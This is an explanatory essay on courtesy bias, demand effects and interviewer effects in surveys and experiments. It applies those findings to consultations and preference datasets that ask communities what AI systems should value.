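# Courtesy bias and demand effects when communities are asked what AI should value

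## What is courtesy bias, and why does it matter for AI?

Courtesy bias is the tendency to give an answer that one thinks will please the asker, or to withhold one that might offend. Survey researchers have written about it since the early 1960s, often with village interviews in mind, where the interviewer is both a stranger and a guest. It now matters for AI because developers, public bodies and researchers ask communities around the world what AI systems should value and how they should behave. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), which reports a global survey, recommends direct feedback from communities over values inferred from internet data, on the grounds that internet data give a distorted picture. However, biases such as courtesy bias can distort direct feedback too.

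Asking people what AI should value, whether by survey, interview, vote or discussion, is called value elicitation, and any organised exercise of this kind is a consultation. In a small hypothetical consultation, a visitor from an AI project goes with the village head to a farmer's house, accepts tea, and shows the farmer a phone assistant that answers questions about crops in her own language. After she has tried it for ten minutes, the visitor asks whether the assistant is good, and whether it should follow his project's proposed rule of saying so when an elder's farming advice is wrong. She tells him that the assistant is very good and the rule is a fine one, and he writes down both replies.

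Those are her reported answers. Her private answers are what she would say if her words could neither please nor offend anyone asking, her neighbours or the sponsor, meaning the organisation that people believe stands behind the questions. Privately, she thinks that the assistant got the name of a common pest wrong, and that a machine has no business correcting old men in front of their families. It is debatable whether a consultation should always seek the private answers, since courtesy may itself be one of her values. But the visitor doesn't know that they differ from the answers she gave.

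### Courtesy and its neighbours

Nobody reading the visitor's notes could tell why the farmer said yes. Courtesy bias is the obvious candidate, because the visitor had carried his assistant a long way and it would be rude to call it poor. A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from what people infer the researcher hopes to find, and it need not look like politeness. If the visitor had started by saying that his project was looking for faults, the farmer might have reported four when she had noticed only one. Courtesy would still have pulled her towards praise. The two effects push answers in the same direction only when the researcher seems to hope for praise, which is the impression most people give when they demonstrate their own product.

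Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good by common standards, whoever is asking. If respecting elders is considered decent in the village, this bias pushes the farmer to reject the rule, while courtesy towards the visitor pushes her to accept it. In the textbook example, more people tell interviewers that they voted than actually did. Krosnick (1999) cautions in *Survey Research* that some of this overreporting comes from faulty memory rather than a wish to look good, because encouraging people to admit that they hadn't voted did little to reduce it, whereas warning them that they might confuse their memories did reduce it.

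Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. An acquiescent farmer who accepts the proposed rule would also accept its opposite, that the assistant should never contradict an elder. Krosnick reports that, on average across seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the typical size of the effect at about 10%. Acquiescence and always choosing the extremes are both response styles, which are habits of using answer scales in a certain way regardless of content.

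An interviewer effect is a difference in answers that depends on the interviewer's characteristics, such as nationality, sex, ethnicity or status. Unlike the others, it is a pattern in the data that could have several causes. Suppose a nurse from the next village hears twice as many complaints about the assistant as the visitor does. People could be holding back from the visitor out of courtesy or fear, or they could be trying to impress the nurse. Interviewers' own opinions can matter too. *Interviewer Effects in Subjective Survey Questions* (2015), a World Bank working paper on Timor-Leste, found that the interviewer's beliefs influenced women more than men. If one visitor conducts every interview, the data can't show an interviewer effect, even though he may have influenced every answer.

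### Where the ideas come from

Emily L. Jones discussed courtesy bias in South-East Asian surveys in a 1963 paper. Demand for surveys was growing in the region. In *Southeast Asia*, Jones described new governments that needed to know which policies were acceptable, to whom and on what terms, and businesses that wanted anything from counts of goods on shop shelves to studies of official attitudes towards foreign firms. The surveys were therefore often for ministries and companies, which respondents might well hesitate to disappoint. An AI developer that consults the public is in a similar position to those governments and asks a similar question.

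Fieldwork in the Philippines in the same decade produced practical advice for interviewers. The US Peace Corps had commissioned a survey of its own impact, known publicly as the University of Hawaii Philippines Project. Between November 1964 and May 1965, 49 Filipino interviewers worked in pairs across 75 municipalities, and the project interviewed 2,248 people. Afterwards, 35 of the field staff met to compare notes, and Lynch and Makil (1982) reported the discussion in *Sociological Surveys in the Rural Philippines*. They repeat, with a cautious "if", the common saying that most Filipinos tell a friendly questioner what they think the questioner wants to hear. They warn interviewers that tone of voice gives away their opinions, and that a follow-up question meant to clarify an answer easily becomes a hint. Respondents also took a repeated question as a judgment on their first answer and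 gave a different one, so interviewers learned to take the blame for having been unclear.

Ordinary villagers avoided saying that they disliked a person or group, so the interviewers asked whom they liked best, then second best, and so on until only the least liked remained. All of this is the testimony of experienced interviewers, and nobody tested it against private answers. But it is very specific, and some of it reflects badly on the interviewers themselves. One admitted to having written down a reply before the respondent had given it.

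While studying hypnosis, Martin Orne looked for a task so pointless that people who were wide awake would refuse to do it, but he couldn't find one. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes giving subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each of which required 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the subjects did. Orne's team then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and begin the next, and they still continued for hours. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked "Why?", whereas others who were asked to do them for an experiment asked "Where?" The groups had three or four people each, and Orne calls the work highly informal.

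He argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and want to be a "good subject". They treat the experiment partly as a puzzle, trying to work out its purpose and then behaving in a way that supports it. He called the cues that reveal the purpose, taken together, the demand characteristics of the situation. They include rumours, the wording of the invitation, the experimenter, the room, and the procedure itself. When researchers give the same test twice with a treatment in between, even a dull student realises that somebody expects a change. Villagers asked for their opinion of AI before and after a demonstration would realise the same.

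Orne thought that people mostly comply without realizing it. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. Subjects who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction. Demand effects can therefore push responses either toward or away from what the experimenter expects.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to the farmer. Orne's volunteers were largely college students who shared the experimenter's hopes for science, and he noted that soldiers may miss cues that are obvious to psychology undergraduates. A farmer who has never encountered a research project may not guess its hypothesis at all, but she does know how to be polite to a guest.

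### Why people shade their answers

People adjust their answers for at least five reasons, and each produces a different error, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as politeness.

Hospitality is the narrowest of them. In the Philippine survey, hosts usually refused payment for board and lodging, and Lynch and Makil describe interviewers pleading that the money would otherwise go back into office funds. Someone who won't take a guest's money is unlikely to tell him that his product is bad. But this kindness covers only what seems to belong to the guest, so a farmer who overpraises the visitor's assistant can still be quite rude about a competitor's. The error should grow if the two share meals or the visitor is visibly proud of his work. It should shrink if the visitor had no part in building the assistant, or if the farmer marks her answer on a slip of paper that the visitor won't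 read in front of her.

Deferential respondents agree with whatever a person of higher rank appears to think. If the village head frowns at the phone, a deferential farmer finds fault with it too, even if that disappoints the guest. Sociologists have used deference to explain acquiescence, arguing that respondents endorse what they believe a higher-status researcher thinks. The evidence for this is split, since Krosnick counts some studies in which people of lower status acquiesced more and just as many that found no such relation. The Philippine interviewers were surer that officials in the room affected answers. Bringing a well-known local helped to quieten a crowd of onlookers, but his presence was likely to influence respondents heavily, especially on questions about local people or events. Deference should weaken when the higher-ranking person leaves, or when the asker is the respondent's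 equal.

People who hope for aid or pay give the answer they think will bring it. If the farmer believes that a good report will bring the project back with free phones, she praises the assistant. If she believes that help goes to the neediest, she may say that the village has no usable advice and hopeless phones, which a researcher could easily mistake for frankness. This motive can therefore produce complaints as readily as compliments, depending on how she thinks the sponsor allocates aid. It should be strong where the sponsor also distributes goods, or where a second paid session seems to depend on the first. A fixed payment, promised beforehand and given whatever she says, should weaken it.

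Frightened people are cautious about everything, including matters in which the visitor has no stake. People in the Philippine survey took the interviewers for Communists, Indonesian spies, detectives, debt collectors and party agents. The project's researchers decided against tape recorders, partly because better-placed respondents would suspect that somebody might use their words against them despite a promise of anonymity. Consultations run on a phone often keep a record of every word. A frightened farmer will say that she doesn't know, or will side with whoever holds power, and she would rather not discuss a rule that lets a machine contradict respected men. Respondents can also have a milder fear of giving wrong answers, and Lynch and Makil note that they fairly often mistook the interview for an examination. Taking names, recording answers and having officials present should increase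 fear, and a promise of anonymity reduces it only if people believe the promise.

A respondent's wish to save effort has little to do with the visitor. Answering well means interpreting the question, searching one's memory, forming a judgement and fitting it to the options. People who are tired or unmotivated cut these steps short and settle for an acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. They agree, pick an early option from a printed list, or give every item the same rating. Krosnick finds this the best-supported explanation of acquiescence, which is more common when questions are hard and when people are tired. Acquiescence is also more common by telephone than face to face, though one would expect the opposite if politeness to a person in the room were the main cause. However, people who care less about a topic do not acquiesce more, which doesn't fit the satisficing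 explanation. The Philippine interviewers could hold a respondent's full attention for half an hour, or an hour at most. They also found that some villagers struggled with hypothetical questions, and a question about what rule an assistant should follow is hypothetical for someone who has used it for ten minutes.

Because these motives respond to different things, reducing one can strengthen another. A long, friendly visit calms fear but strengthens the wish to please a guest. Bringing the village head reassures a farmer who suspects the visitors are spies, but the village head is also the person she is least likely to contradict.

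### What a bigger sample cannot fix

A simple model keeps the parts of the problem separate:

reported answer = private answer + shift caused by the situation + random error

Random error covers slips of the finger, misheard words and passing moods, and it is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. The shift is the change in a consistent direction that the situation causes, through any of the motives above. Saving effort contributes to both terms, since careless clicking adds random error and habitual agreement moves answers consistently toward "agree".

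Suppose villagers rate the assistant from 1 to 5, their private average is 3.0, and the visit adds 0.5 to it. Individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, because of random error and real differences between people. If the project picks people at random and they answer independently, the resulting uncertainty in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. That is 0.1 with 100 people and 0.01 with 10,000. The project should expect to report an average of 3.5 in both cases.

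The typical total error combines the two parts as the square root of (shift² + standard deviation²/n), where n is the number of people. That comes to 0.51 points for 100 people and 0.50 for 10,000, so interviewing a hundred times as many people barely reduces the error. It does make the estimate look more precise, because the usual 95% interval narrows from about 3.3–3.7 to 3.48–3.52, but neither interval contains the true private average.

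Courtesy bias does not distort a comparison if it raises both sets of ratings equally. If the visit adds 0.5 to the ratings of two assistants, the difference between them stays the same. This is also true of two villages if both are equally polite to this particular visitor. But if politeness adds 0.5 to one village's ratings and 0.1 to the other's, villages that privately agree will appear to differ by 0.4, and an analyst could mistake that gap for a difference in values.

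Unrepresentative sampling is a separate problem. If the visitor spoke only to men who own phones and live near the road, even frank answers would give a wrong picture of the village. Krosnick gives the example of the polls that wrongly predicted Dewey would beat Truman in the 1948 US election because of how pollsters had chosen their respondents. Random selection addresses that problem but not the farmer's politeness. A secret ballot among phone owners would draw franker answers, but still from the wrong people. A United Nations survey manual also separates sampling from non-sampling errors, and divides each into variable error and bias.

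The model is simpler than reality in two ways. First, the shift is unlikely to be the same for everyone, because a villager who privately rates the assistant 5 cannot go any higher, while one who privately rates it 1 has the most disapproval to hide. Courtesy therefore tends to narrow the range of answers, which can make a divided village look united. Second, some people have no private answer. Respondents in several studies that Krosnick cites gave opinions on objects that the researchers had made up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the people who label AI training data, placing their responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no signal, to genuine preferences.

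### What happens to the answer afterwards

Consultations about AI produce several kinds of output. A collective constitution is a set of written principles for an AI model that its makers draw from public statements and votes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI among participatory projects. An alignment assembly is an organised public discussion or vote meant to guide how people build or govern AI. A preference dataset collects people's ratings of AI responses, or choices among them, for use in training or testing models. One example is PRISM, which drew on participants from many countries. A polite yes in an ordinary poll misleads whoever reads the poll, but in these consultations it can become a rule that a model follows with people who never met the visitor, including the farmer's neighbours, who may share her private view of the rule.

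Direct measurements of courtesy bias in such consultations are scarce. There is better evidence that the way people are asked affects their answers, and that models trained on those answers inherit the effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question people answered when stating their preferences. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements.) When the question steered people towards a particular theory of preference, an algorithm built on that theory more often learned near-optimal behaviour from their answers. The researchers intended this shift, but a consultation could produce one by accident. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6%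 of prompts. A developer might not notice such problems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to detect that experimenters had swapped their stated preferences, and reward models, the programs that learn to score responses as people would, learned from the unstable labels without any visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

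## How much does the person asking change the answer?

A real experiment closely resembles the case of the farmer who praises her visitor's phone assistant. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, to find out how much people favour a technology because the person asking made it. Other researchers have varied the interviewer's race, ethnicity or familiarity, or studied who people suspect sent the interviewer. They worked mostly in Africa, and mostly with questions unrelated to technology.

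### Two phones in Bangalore

The men were 250 auto rickshaw (three-wheeled taxi) drivers and 200 students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate school. Each watched a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other. The interviewer told him that she was trying to improve video players and that both phones would play the same video, but that one of them used "my new player". She asked for his honest opinion on which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In the first experiment the two clips were identical, so "the same" was the correct answer.

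Two female graduate students did the interviews. One was a white foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month, and the other was an Indian who had grown up in the neighbourhood. The drivers spoke limited English, so the local woman translated whenever the foreigner interviewed them. Each woman interviewed students on her own, in English.

In the second experiment, the team put a much worse copy of the clip on one phone, with less than a twentieth of the pixels and half the frame rate, and the interviewer claimed that one as hers. The team also ran interviews in which she claimed neither, to check that the men could see the difference. Each set of three counts covers 50 men.

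| Respondents and interviewer | Identical clips: hers / other / same | One clip degraded: worse / better / same |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreigner with translator | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Drivers, neither clip hers | not run | 4 / 38 / 8 |
| Students, foreigner | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 / 14 / 12 | not run |
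| Students, neither clip hers | not run | 1 / 47 / 2 |

When the videos were identical and the foreign interviewer asked, 35 drivers preferred her video, 7 preferred the other and 8 saw no difference. When the local interviewer asked, 22 drivers correctly said the videos looked the same.

The degraded clip is the harder test of politeness because being polite meant preferring a visibly blurred video. Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred it when nobody claimed it as theirs, compared with 18 when the local interviewer said it was hers and 27 when the foreign interviewer did. Ownership accounts for most of that increase, raising the share from 8% to 36%, and the foreigner and her translator raised it further to 54%. Students were less affected, but 10 of 50 still preferred the degraded clip when the interviewer said it was hers.

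A company that had sent only the foreign interviewer would have found that more drivers preferred its worse player, by 27 to 19, while one that had sent only the local woman would have found the reverse. Chance could explain the foreigner's result, so a careful analyst would have reported no clear preference. Even that would have been misleading, because drivers preferred the better clip by 38 to 4 when nobody had a stake in it.

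Dell and colleagues doubt that the men were just being polite, because their explanations were so detailed. One student, who had watched two identical clips, said the interviewer's had less blur because of its better frame rate. A driver complained that the colours on the other phone were too light and asked whether the interviewer's player would go on sale. If these men believed what they said, the situation had changed what they thought as well as what they reported. But the script asked every man "Why?", and someone who was only giving a polite compliment would also have needed a reason for it. The team had no private measure, such as a slip of paper or a choice of which player to take home, that could show whether the men meant what they said. Another driver offered to demonstrate the difference, then asked the interviewer not to be cross if his honest opinion "wasn't the right one".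 He seems to have thought the interview was a test, as some Philippine villagers had in the 1960s.

### How far to trust the Bangalore numbers

The study used only one interviewer of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of being foreign from the effect of the foreigner's manner. She may have been warmer, or more obviously proud of her video player, and interviewing another thousand drivers wouldn't rule that out. A better design has the same interviewers vary their appearance. *Who's Asking?* (Adida, Ferree and colleagues, 2016) describes how Blaydes and Gillum did this in Egypt. Muslim women conducted interviews sometimes in a headscarf and sometimes in secular clothes, and respondents professed more personal piety when the interviewer wore a headscarf.

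The translator is a second complication. Drivers who met the foreigner faced two women, and those who met the local interviewer faced one, so the extra praise could come from the foreigner's status, the second person or both. Dell and colleagues accept that they can't tell these apart, and point out that foreign researchers usually bring a translator. All the respondents were men and both interviewers were women, so the experiment doesn't show what women would have said, or what men would have said to a man.

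The paper's best-known figure is that drivers favoured the foreigner's video by five to one. That ratio is 35 to 7 and excludes the 8 men who saw no difference. The local interviewer's ratio, about two to one, excludes 22 such men. Seeing no difference was the correct answer, so excluding these men hides one of the larger differences between the groups. The five-to-one ratio is also unstable because its denominator is only 7. If three of the 35 had picked the other phone, it would have been about three to one.

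Among drivers who expressed a preference in the first experiment, the gap between the foreign and the local interviewer was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 13% of the time. In the second experiment that probability was 4.9%, just under the conventional 5% threshold. Including the drivers who answered "same" reverses which result is significant. In the first experiment, 70% of the drivers interviewed by the foreigner chose the foreigner's video, while 38% of those interviewed by the local woman chose hers, and a chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.1%. In the second, the shares are 54% and 36%, and the probability is about 7%. The foreigner probably did draw extra praise, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the men who saw no difference are counted. There is much stronger evidence that drivers favoured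 whichever video belonged to the interviewer, as 103 men in the first experiment chose that video and 41 chose the other.

### Generosity in front of a foreigner

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi tested whether a foreigner's presence changes how much money people give away, rather than what they say. For *The white-man effect* (2015), they ran dictator games in 60 villages in Sierra Leone. In a dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another person, who has no say. The team randomly varied whether a white foreigner was present, and players gave 19% more when one was, or about 119 for every 100 they would otherwise have given.

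In *White man's burden?*, a post on the blog of CSAE, an Oxford research centre, Cilliers describes the uncomfortable "special treatment" he received during his fieldwork. One explanation the team considered is a demand effect, in which players try to impress the foreigner by being generous. If so, their gifts would be a poorer guide to how they treat each other when he is not there.

The 19% is an average, and Devpolicy Blog's *Fortnightly links* (2014) mentions that some of the villages were exceptions. Hope of aid might explain this, since it can push people's answers in either direction.

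### Interviewers from the same country

Adida and colleagues studied the Afrobarometer, a series of face-to-face opinion surveys in African countries, for which local organisers hire local interviewers. They found out the ethnicity of more than 1,100 interviewers in 14 countries and compared people's answers to interviewers from their own ethnic group with answers to interviewers from other groups.

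Some raw differences are very large. Among White South Africans, 17% of those with a White interviewer said life was better than under apartheid, compared with 45% of those with a Black interviewer. In Kenya, 26% of people said they trusted Kenyans from other ethnic groups when the interviewer came from their own group, and 35% when the interviewer didn't. In Uganda, 23% said they felt more attached to their ethnic group than to the country when the interviewer shared their ethnicity, and 17% when the interviewer didn't.

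However, the Afrobarometer doesn't assign interviewers at random. It tries to interview people in their home languages, and 82% of Xhosa respondents in South Africa spoke to a Xhosa interviewer, where random assignment would have given less than 5%. Someone in a mixed city is more likely to meet an interviewer from another group, and may well trust other groups more anyway. Adida and colleagues therefore adjusted for region, ethnic group, education, interview language and other factors. They also checked the results by comparing people who had the same interviewer, which removes any difference in interviewers' manner or skill, and most of the findings held.

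After these adjustments, the average effects across the 14 countries were modest. People who spoke to an outsider were somewhat more likely to approve of the president, prefer democracy and say that they had voted. Most differences in reported hunger, lack of cash and lack of clean water were too small to distinguish from chance. But the effects between Black and White South Africans were up to ten times the average. Elsewhere, effects were also generally larger when the interviewer and respondent came from groups that compete in national politics.

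Politeness does not explain all of these differences. White South Africans praised the president, who was Black, more warmly to a Black interviewer than to a White one. But Black South Africans rated him lower when the interviewer was White, and were also more willing to say that they had gone without food or cash. Adida and colleagues suspect that they wanted to remind White interviewers how unequal the country still was. An analyst who assumed that everybody flatters outsiders, and marked down all the praise to correct for it, would move the Black respondents' answers further from their real views.

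In *Be Wary of Those Who Ask* (2020), Di Maio and Fiala report on a large experiment in Uganda that paired interviewers and respondents at random, so that interviewers would not systematically meet different kinds of people. For many questions, it hardly mattered who asked. For questions about political preferences, though, the interviewer could account for more than 30% of the variation in answers. That figure is a share of the differences between respondents' answers, not the share of people who changed their minds.

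For the same experiment, *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?* (Baseler, Chen and Ginn, 2026) cites shifts of 0.40 to 0.55 standard deviations when urban interviewers asked rural people about very sensitive matters, such as support for opposition parties. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of half a standard deviation moves someone from the middle of a hundred people to about 69th place.

### Who people think sent the interviewer

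Afrobarometer interviewers introduce themselves as working for an independent research organisation, not for the government or any party. At the end they ask, "who do you think sent us to do this interview?" Despite this introduction, 53% of people over five rounds of the survey named the government, 32% named an independent body and 15% said they didn't know.

*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg, 2017) compared the first two groups, using more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. In Guinea, 56% of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot", compared with 31% of those who didn't. In Ghana, which is far more democratic, the gap was 4 percentage points. Across the continent, the gaps in approval of leaders and trust in ruling parties were large in autocratic countries and small or absent in democratic ones. Trust in neighbours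 and relatives mostly showed no gap anywhere, except in one earlier, smaller survey round. A later version, *The autocratic bias* (2022), reached much the same conclusion with 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

The main weakness of the design is that these beliefs weren't assigned at random. A Guinean who supports Condé may find it natural that the government wants his opinion, in which case his trust is real and came before the belief. Tannenberg adjusted for age, education, poverty and a few other factors, but deliberately left out political attitudes because frightened people would misreport those too. Since there was no gap in trust in neighbours, one group is unlikely to be more trusting in general, but it may still contain more of the president's supporters.

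Changes within a country are more persuasive. Kenya had no significant gap in 2003 or 2005. After the political violence of 2007 and 2008, which killed some 1,300 people, Kenyans who thought the government was behind the survey were 12 points more likely to say they trusted the president a lot. Fear is a good explanation, though the violence could also have changed which Kenyans suspected the government. Sudan doesn't fit the theory, because people there who suspected the government reported less trust in President al-Bashir.

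People who think the government is asking may hide their fear of speaking even when asked about it directly, because admitting it is itself risky. Tannenberg cites an Ethiopian study by Mattes and Teka in which people who thought the state had ordered the survey were *less* likely to say that they feared talking about politics.

### Strangers, neighbours and familiar faces

Survey organisations have usually believed that people answer strangers more honestly than local interviewers. In *Testing social theory with a survey experiment* (2012), Sana, Weinreb and Stecklov explain that the practice of sending strangers owes much to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who described the stranger as an objective figure to whom people willingly tell their secrets. They contrast this with a large body of research that links trust and truth-telling to intimacy, and note that nobody had tested Simmel's idea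 by experiment.

Weinreb questioned the use of strangers as interviewers in *The Limitations of Stranger-Interviewers in Rural Kenya* (2006) because attitudes towards strangers differ between cultures. According to Dell and colleagues, he found that Kenyans admitted lying to interviewers their community didn't know because they suspected the interviewers' motives. Dell's team had seen Westerners receive special treatment in India. People may therefore give an outsider compliments in Bangalore and evasive answers in rural Kenya, and a project that sent the same person to both places could mistake this for a difference in opinion.

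Sana, Stecklov and Weinreb compared interviewers from inside the community with outsiders in an experiment in the Dominican Republic. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, described it as almost the only systematic work on the question. The blog also mentions an observational study of low-income housing in the United States, in which local interviewers did not raise participation or appear to win more trust.

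The Dominican answers differed depending on whether the interviewer was an insider or an outsider. A review on the World Bank blog attributes part of the difference to the interviewers' own characteristics, and notes that the two groups overlapped too little in age to rule it out completely as a cause. Part of the difference seemed to come from being an insider or an outsider. The reviewer was still unsure which answers were true, and saw good reasons why both kinds of interviewer might hear skewed ones. Comparing the conflicting answers can't settle this. If a family tells a neighbour it has no savings and tells a stranger it has plenty, it could be hiding money from the neighbour or showing off to the stranger, and finding out would require evidence such as a bank book.

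Baseler and colleagues separated knowing the interviewer from living near her. They had already surveyed small business owners in Kampala, Uganda, and for a new round they randomly assigned each person either a familiar interviewer from an earlier round or a new one. Of the 1,067 people they approached, 836 took part. In most cases, respondents knew the familiar interviewer only from a single interview of about 52 minutes, at least eight months before. These interviewers were still professionals whom respondents barely knew, not relatives or neighbors.

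On sensitive topics such as refugees, domestic violence and HIV, people gave familiar interviewers fewer of the answers that the government, aid organisations and most other respondents would approve of. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations. If familiarity had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 3%, or 9% after correcting for testing several outcomes, so the evidence is only suggestive. Familiarity had no significant effect on people's answers about their businesses, income or life satisfaction.

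The largest change was among refugees, who made up only about an eighth of the sample. When a new interviewer asked whether they felt connected with Uganda, 64% said yes. The share was 27 percentage points lower with a familiar interviewer. Baseler and colleagues interpret the less socially approved answers as more truthful. This assumes that people who distort their answers do so towards the prevailing norm, which is reasonable here but would be wrong if, say, respondents had come to think that their interviewer privately disliked the norm.

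Familiarity with the interviewer should help when people hold back because they don't know what the interviewer wants or who will see their answers. By a second meeting, they have some evidence that talking is safe, because nothing bad came of the first. Familiarity should do harm when the risk comes from who else the interviewer knows. A neighbour understands local jokes and is unlikely to be mistaken for a tax inspector, but she may be related to the person under discussion, and she will still live nearby after the interview.

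The farmer could probably tell a neighbour that the assistant got a pest's name wrong, because nobody in the village made the assistant. But suppose her cousin privately thinks half of the elders' farming advice is useless, and would welcome an assistant that said so. He has good reason to keep that from an interviewer whose uncle is one of the elders, but he might tell the nurse from the next village, particularly if she had visited before. No study has compared interviewers on questions like these, so this is a guess based on the Kenyan, Dominican and Ugandan work. If it is right, the best interviewer depends on the question as much as on the place.

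### Which results carry over to questions about AI

Only the Bangalore team asked for opinions about a technology.

| Study | What people answered or did | Where the difference in asker came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dell and colleagues | Judged the quality of a video player | One foreign and one local interviewer, each claiming a player as hers |
| Cilliers and colleagues | Shared money | Random presence of a white foreigner |
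| Adida and colleagues | Gave views on politics and ethnic relations, and reported hardship | Non-random assignment, with statistical adjustment |
| Di Maio and Fiala | Answered many kinds of question, with large effects on political preferences | Random pairing |
| Tannenberg | Rated leaders, institutions and neighbours | Respondents' own beliefs about the sponsor |
| Baseler and colleagues | Reported business facts, income, well-being and views on social norms | Random assignment of a familiar or a new interviewer |

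The Bangalore result applies most directly when a developer demonstrates an assistant in person and asks whether it is any good. The error would probably run in the same direction in that setting, but its size may differ because the drivers in 2011 had little experience with smartphones and judged after one short clip, while people who use an assistant every day may have firmer opinions of it. Web forms completed without an interviewer are a different situation, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

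None of these researchers asked what a machine should value. A question about whether an assistant should contradict elders, or how it should talk about refugees, resembles the Ugandan questions on social norms more than the video test, and answers to those Ugandan questions shifted because of what respectable people are supposed to think. For a question about whether the government should use AI to watch public places, Tannenberg's comparison is the closest guide, and it gives reason to doubt any enthusiasm expressed in an autocratic country. Factual questions, such as whether a household owns a phone, are probably the safest, since interviewers had little effect on factual answers about businesses in Kampala.

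Watching what people do with an assistant, instead of asking what they think of it, may not avoid the problem, although Dell and colleagues recommend indirect measures of this kind as a check on stated opinions. The Sierra Leonean villagers were giving away real money, and they still behaved differently when a foreigner was there.

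## Are demand effects usually large?

In online experiments, telling participants what result the researchers expect usually changes their answers very little. But in an experiment in Bangalore, the share of drivers who preferred a visibly blurred video rose from 8% to 54% when a foreign interviewer said it was hers. How much someone planning a consultation should worry about courtesy bias therefore depends on whether it more closely resembles the online experiments or the Bangalore one.

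### Pushing answers on purpose

Nobody can directly observe how people would answer if they had no wish to please the researcher. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) address this by deliberately adding demand effects in both directions. One randomly chosen group reads the usual instructions plus a sentence saying that the researchers expect high answers, and another reads that they expect low ones. If people like to please, the first message makes answers too high and the second makes them too low, so the average without demand effects lies between the two groups' averages. The gap between those averages is also the most that demand could distort the study's results without an added message.

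The messages come in two strengths. The weak one begins "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and ends with, for example, giving more, or less, than they normally would. The wording is awkward but true, because the researchers did expect people who read the "more" version to give more. The strong one tells participants "You will do us a favor" if they give more, or less.

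The table shows the average number of cents people gave when they had a dollar to share in a dictator game. The weak and strong messages were tested in separate experiments, which is why the averages without a message differ.

| Message | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Give more | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| No message | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| Give less | 31.8 | 25.1 |

The demand-free average was between 25.1 and 43.4 cents based on the strong messages, and between 31.8 and 38.2 based on the weak ones. The method can't determine where in the range the average falls. The 28.2 cents that people gave without a message could be too high, since some of them may have guessed that the researchers hoped for generosity. In the weak experiment, people without a message gave half a cent less than those whom the researchers had pushed to give less. The reverse would be expected, but a gap that small is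 well within chance.

The range is valid only under two assumptions, one of which is that people on average move in the direction of the push. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having about 1,000 people play a game twice, adding a strong message the second time. About 65% changed their answer in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

The other assumption is that the push is stronger than any hint the study already gives. Nobody can test this directly, but the paper's model shows what it requires. Score a participant's belief about what the researcher wants from −1 (certainly low answers) to +1 (certainly high ones), with 0 for no idea. If the setting alone would produce a belief of s, and the message alone a belief of m, the two together produce

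belief = (s + m) / (1 + s × m)

Suppose a demonstration has left the farmer fairly sure that the visitor wants praise, so that s is 0.5. A mild message that he expects low ratings, with m at −0.3, changes her belief to 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24. She still thinks he wants praise, so she still flatters him. If her neighbours do the same, even the "low" group's average is above their private average, and the range doesn't include the private average. A forceful message, with m at −0.8, changes her belief to −0.3/0.6, or −0.5, and the range then includes it. So the message has to be at least as convincing as the setting. That is plausible for a web page with a few dull instructions, but much less plausible when the visitor has just demonstrated his own assistant.

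To reduce demand effects, interviewers often say that there are no right or wrong answers. In the 2017 working-paper version, the same model predicts that saying this weakens the hint participants get from the setting but doesn't remove it, unless they believe the statement completely or take it as a clearer account of what the researcher already wanted.

### What happened online

About 19,000 people took part in the seven experiments. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the rest came from a panel that resembled the US population. Between them, they did 11 tasks, including sharing money, making risky investments, reporting their own coin flips and pressing two keys for ten minutes.

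With weak messages, the upward and downward groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and for most tasks the difference was indistinguishable from zero. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. With strong messages, which asked participants for a favour, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move someone to about the 73rd percentile, and it ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. Ordinary studies don't ask for favours, so de Quidt and colleagues take the weak messages as the better guide and conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest.

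The weak messages had small effects even though people understood them. In the dictator game, 54% of those who read the weak "more" message thought the researchers wanted large gifts, compared with 23% of those who read the weak "less" message. For the strong messages, the shares were 65% and 24%. So knowing what a researcher expects seems to matter less than having a reason to provide it. The strong wording may also have made people more certain of what the researchers wanted, which a two-option question can't measure.

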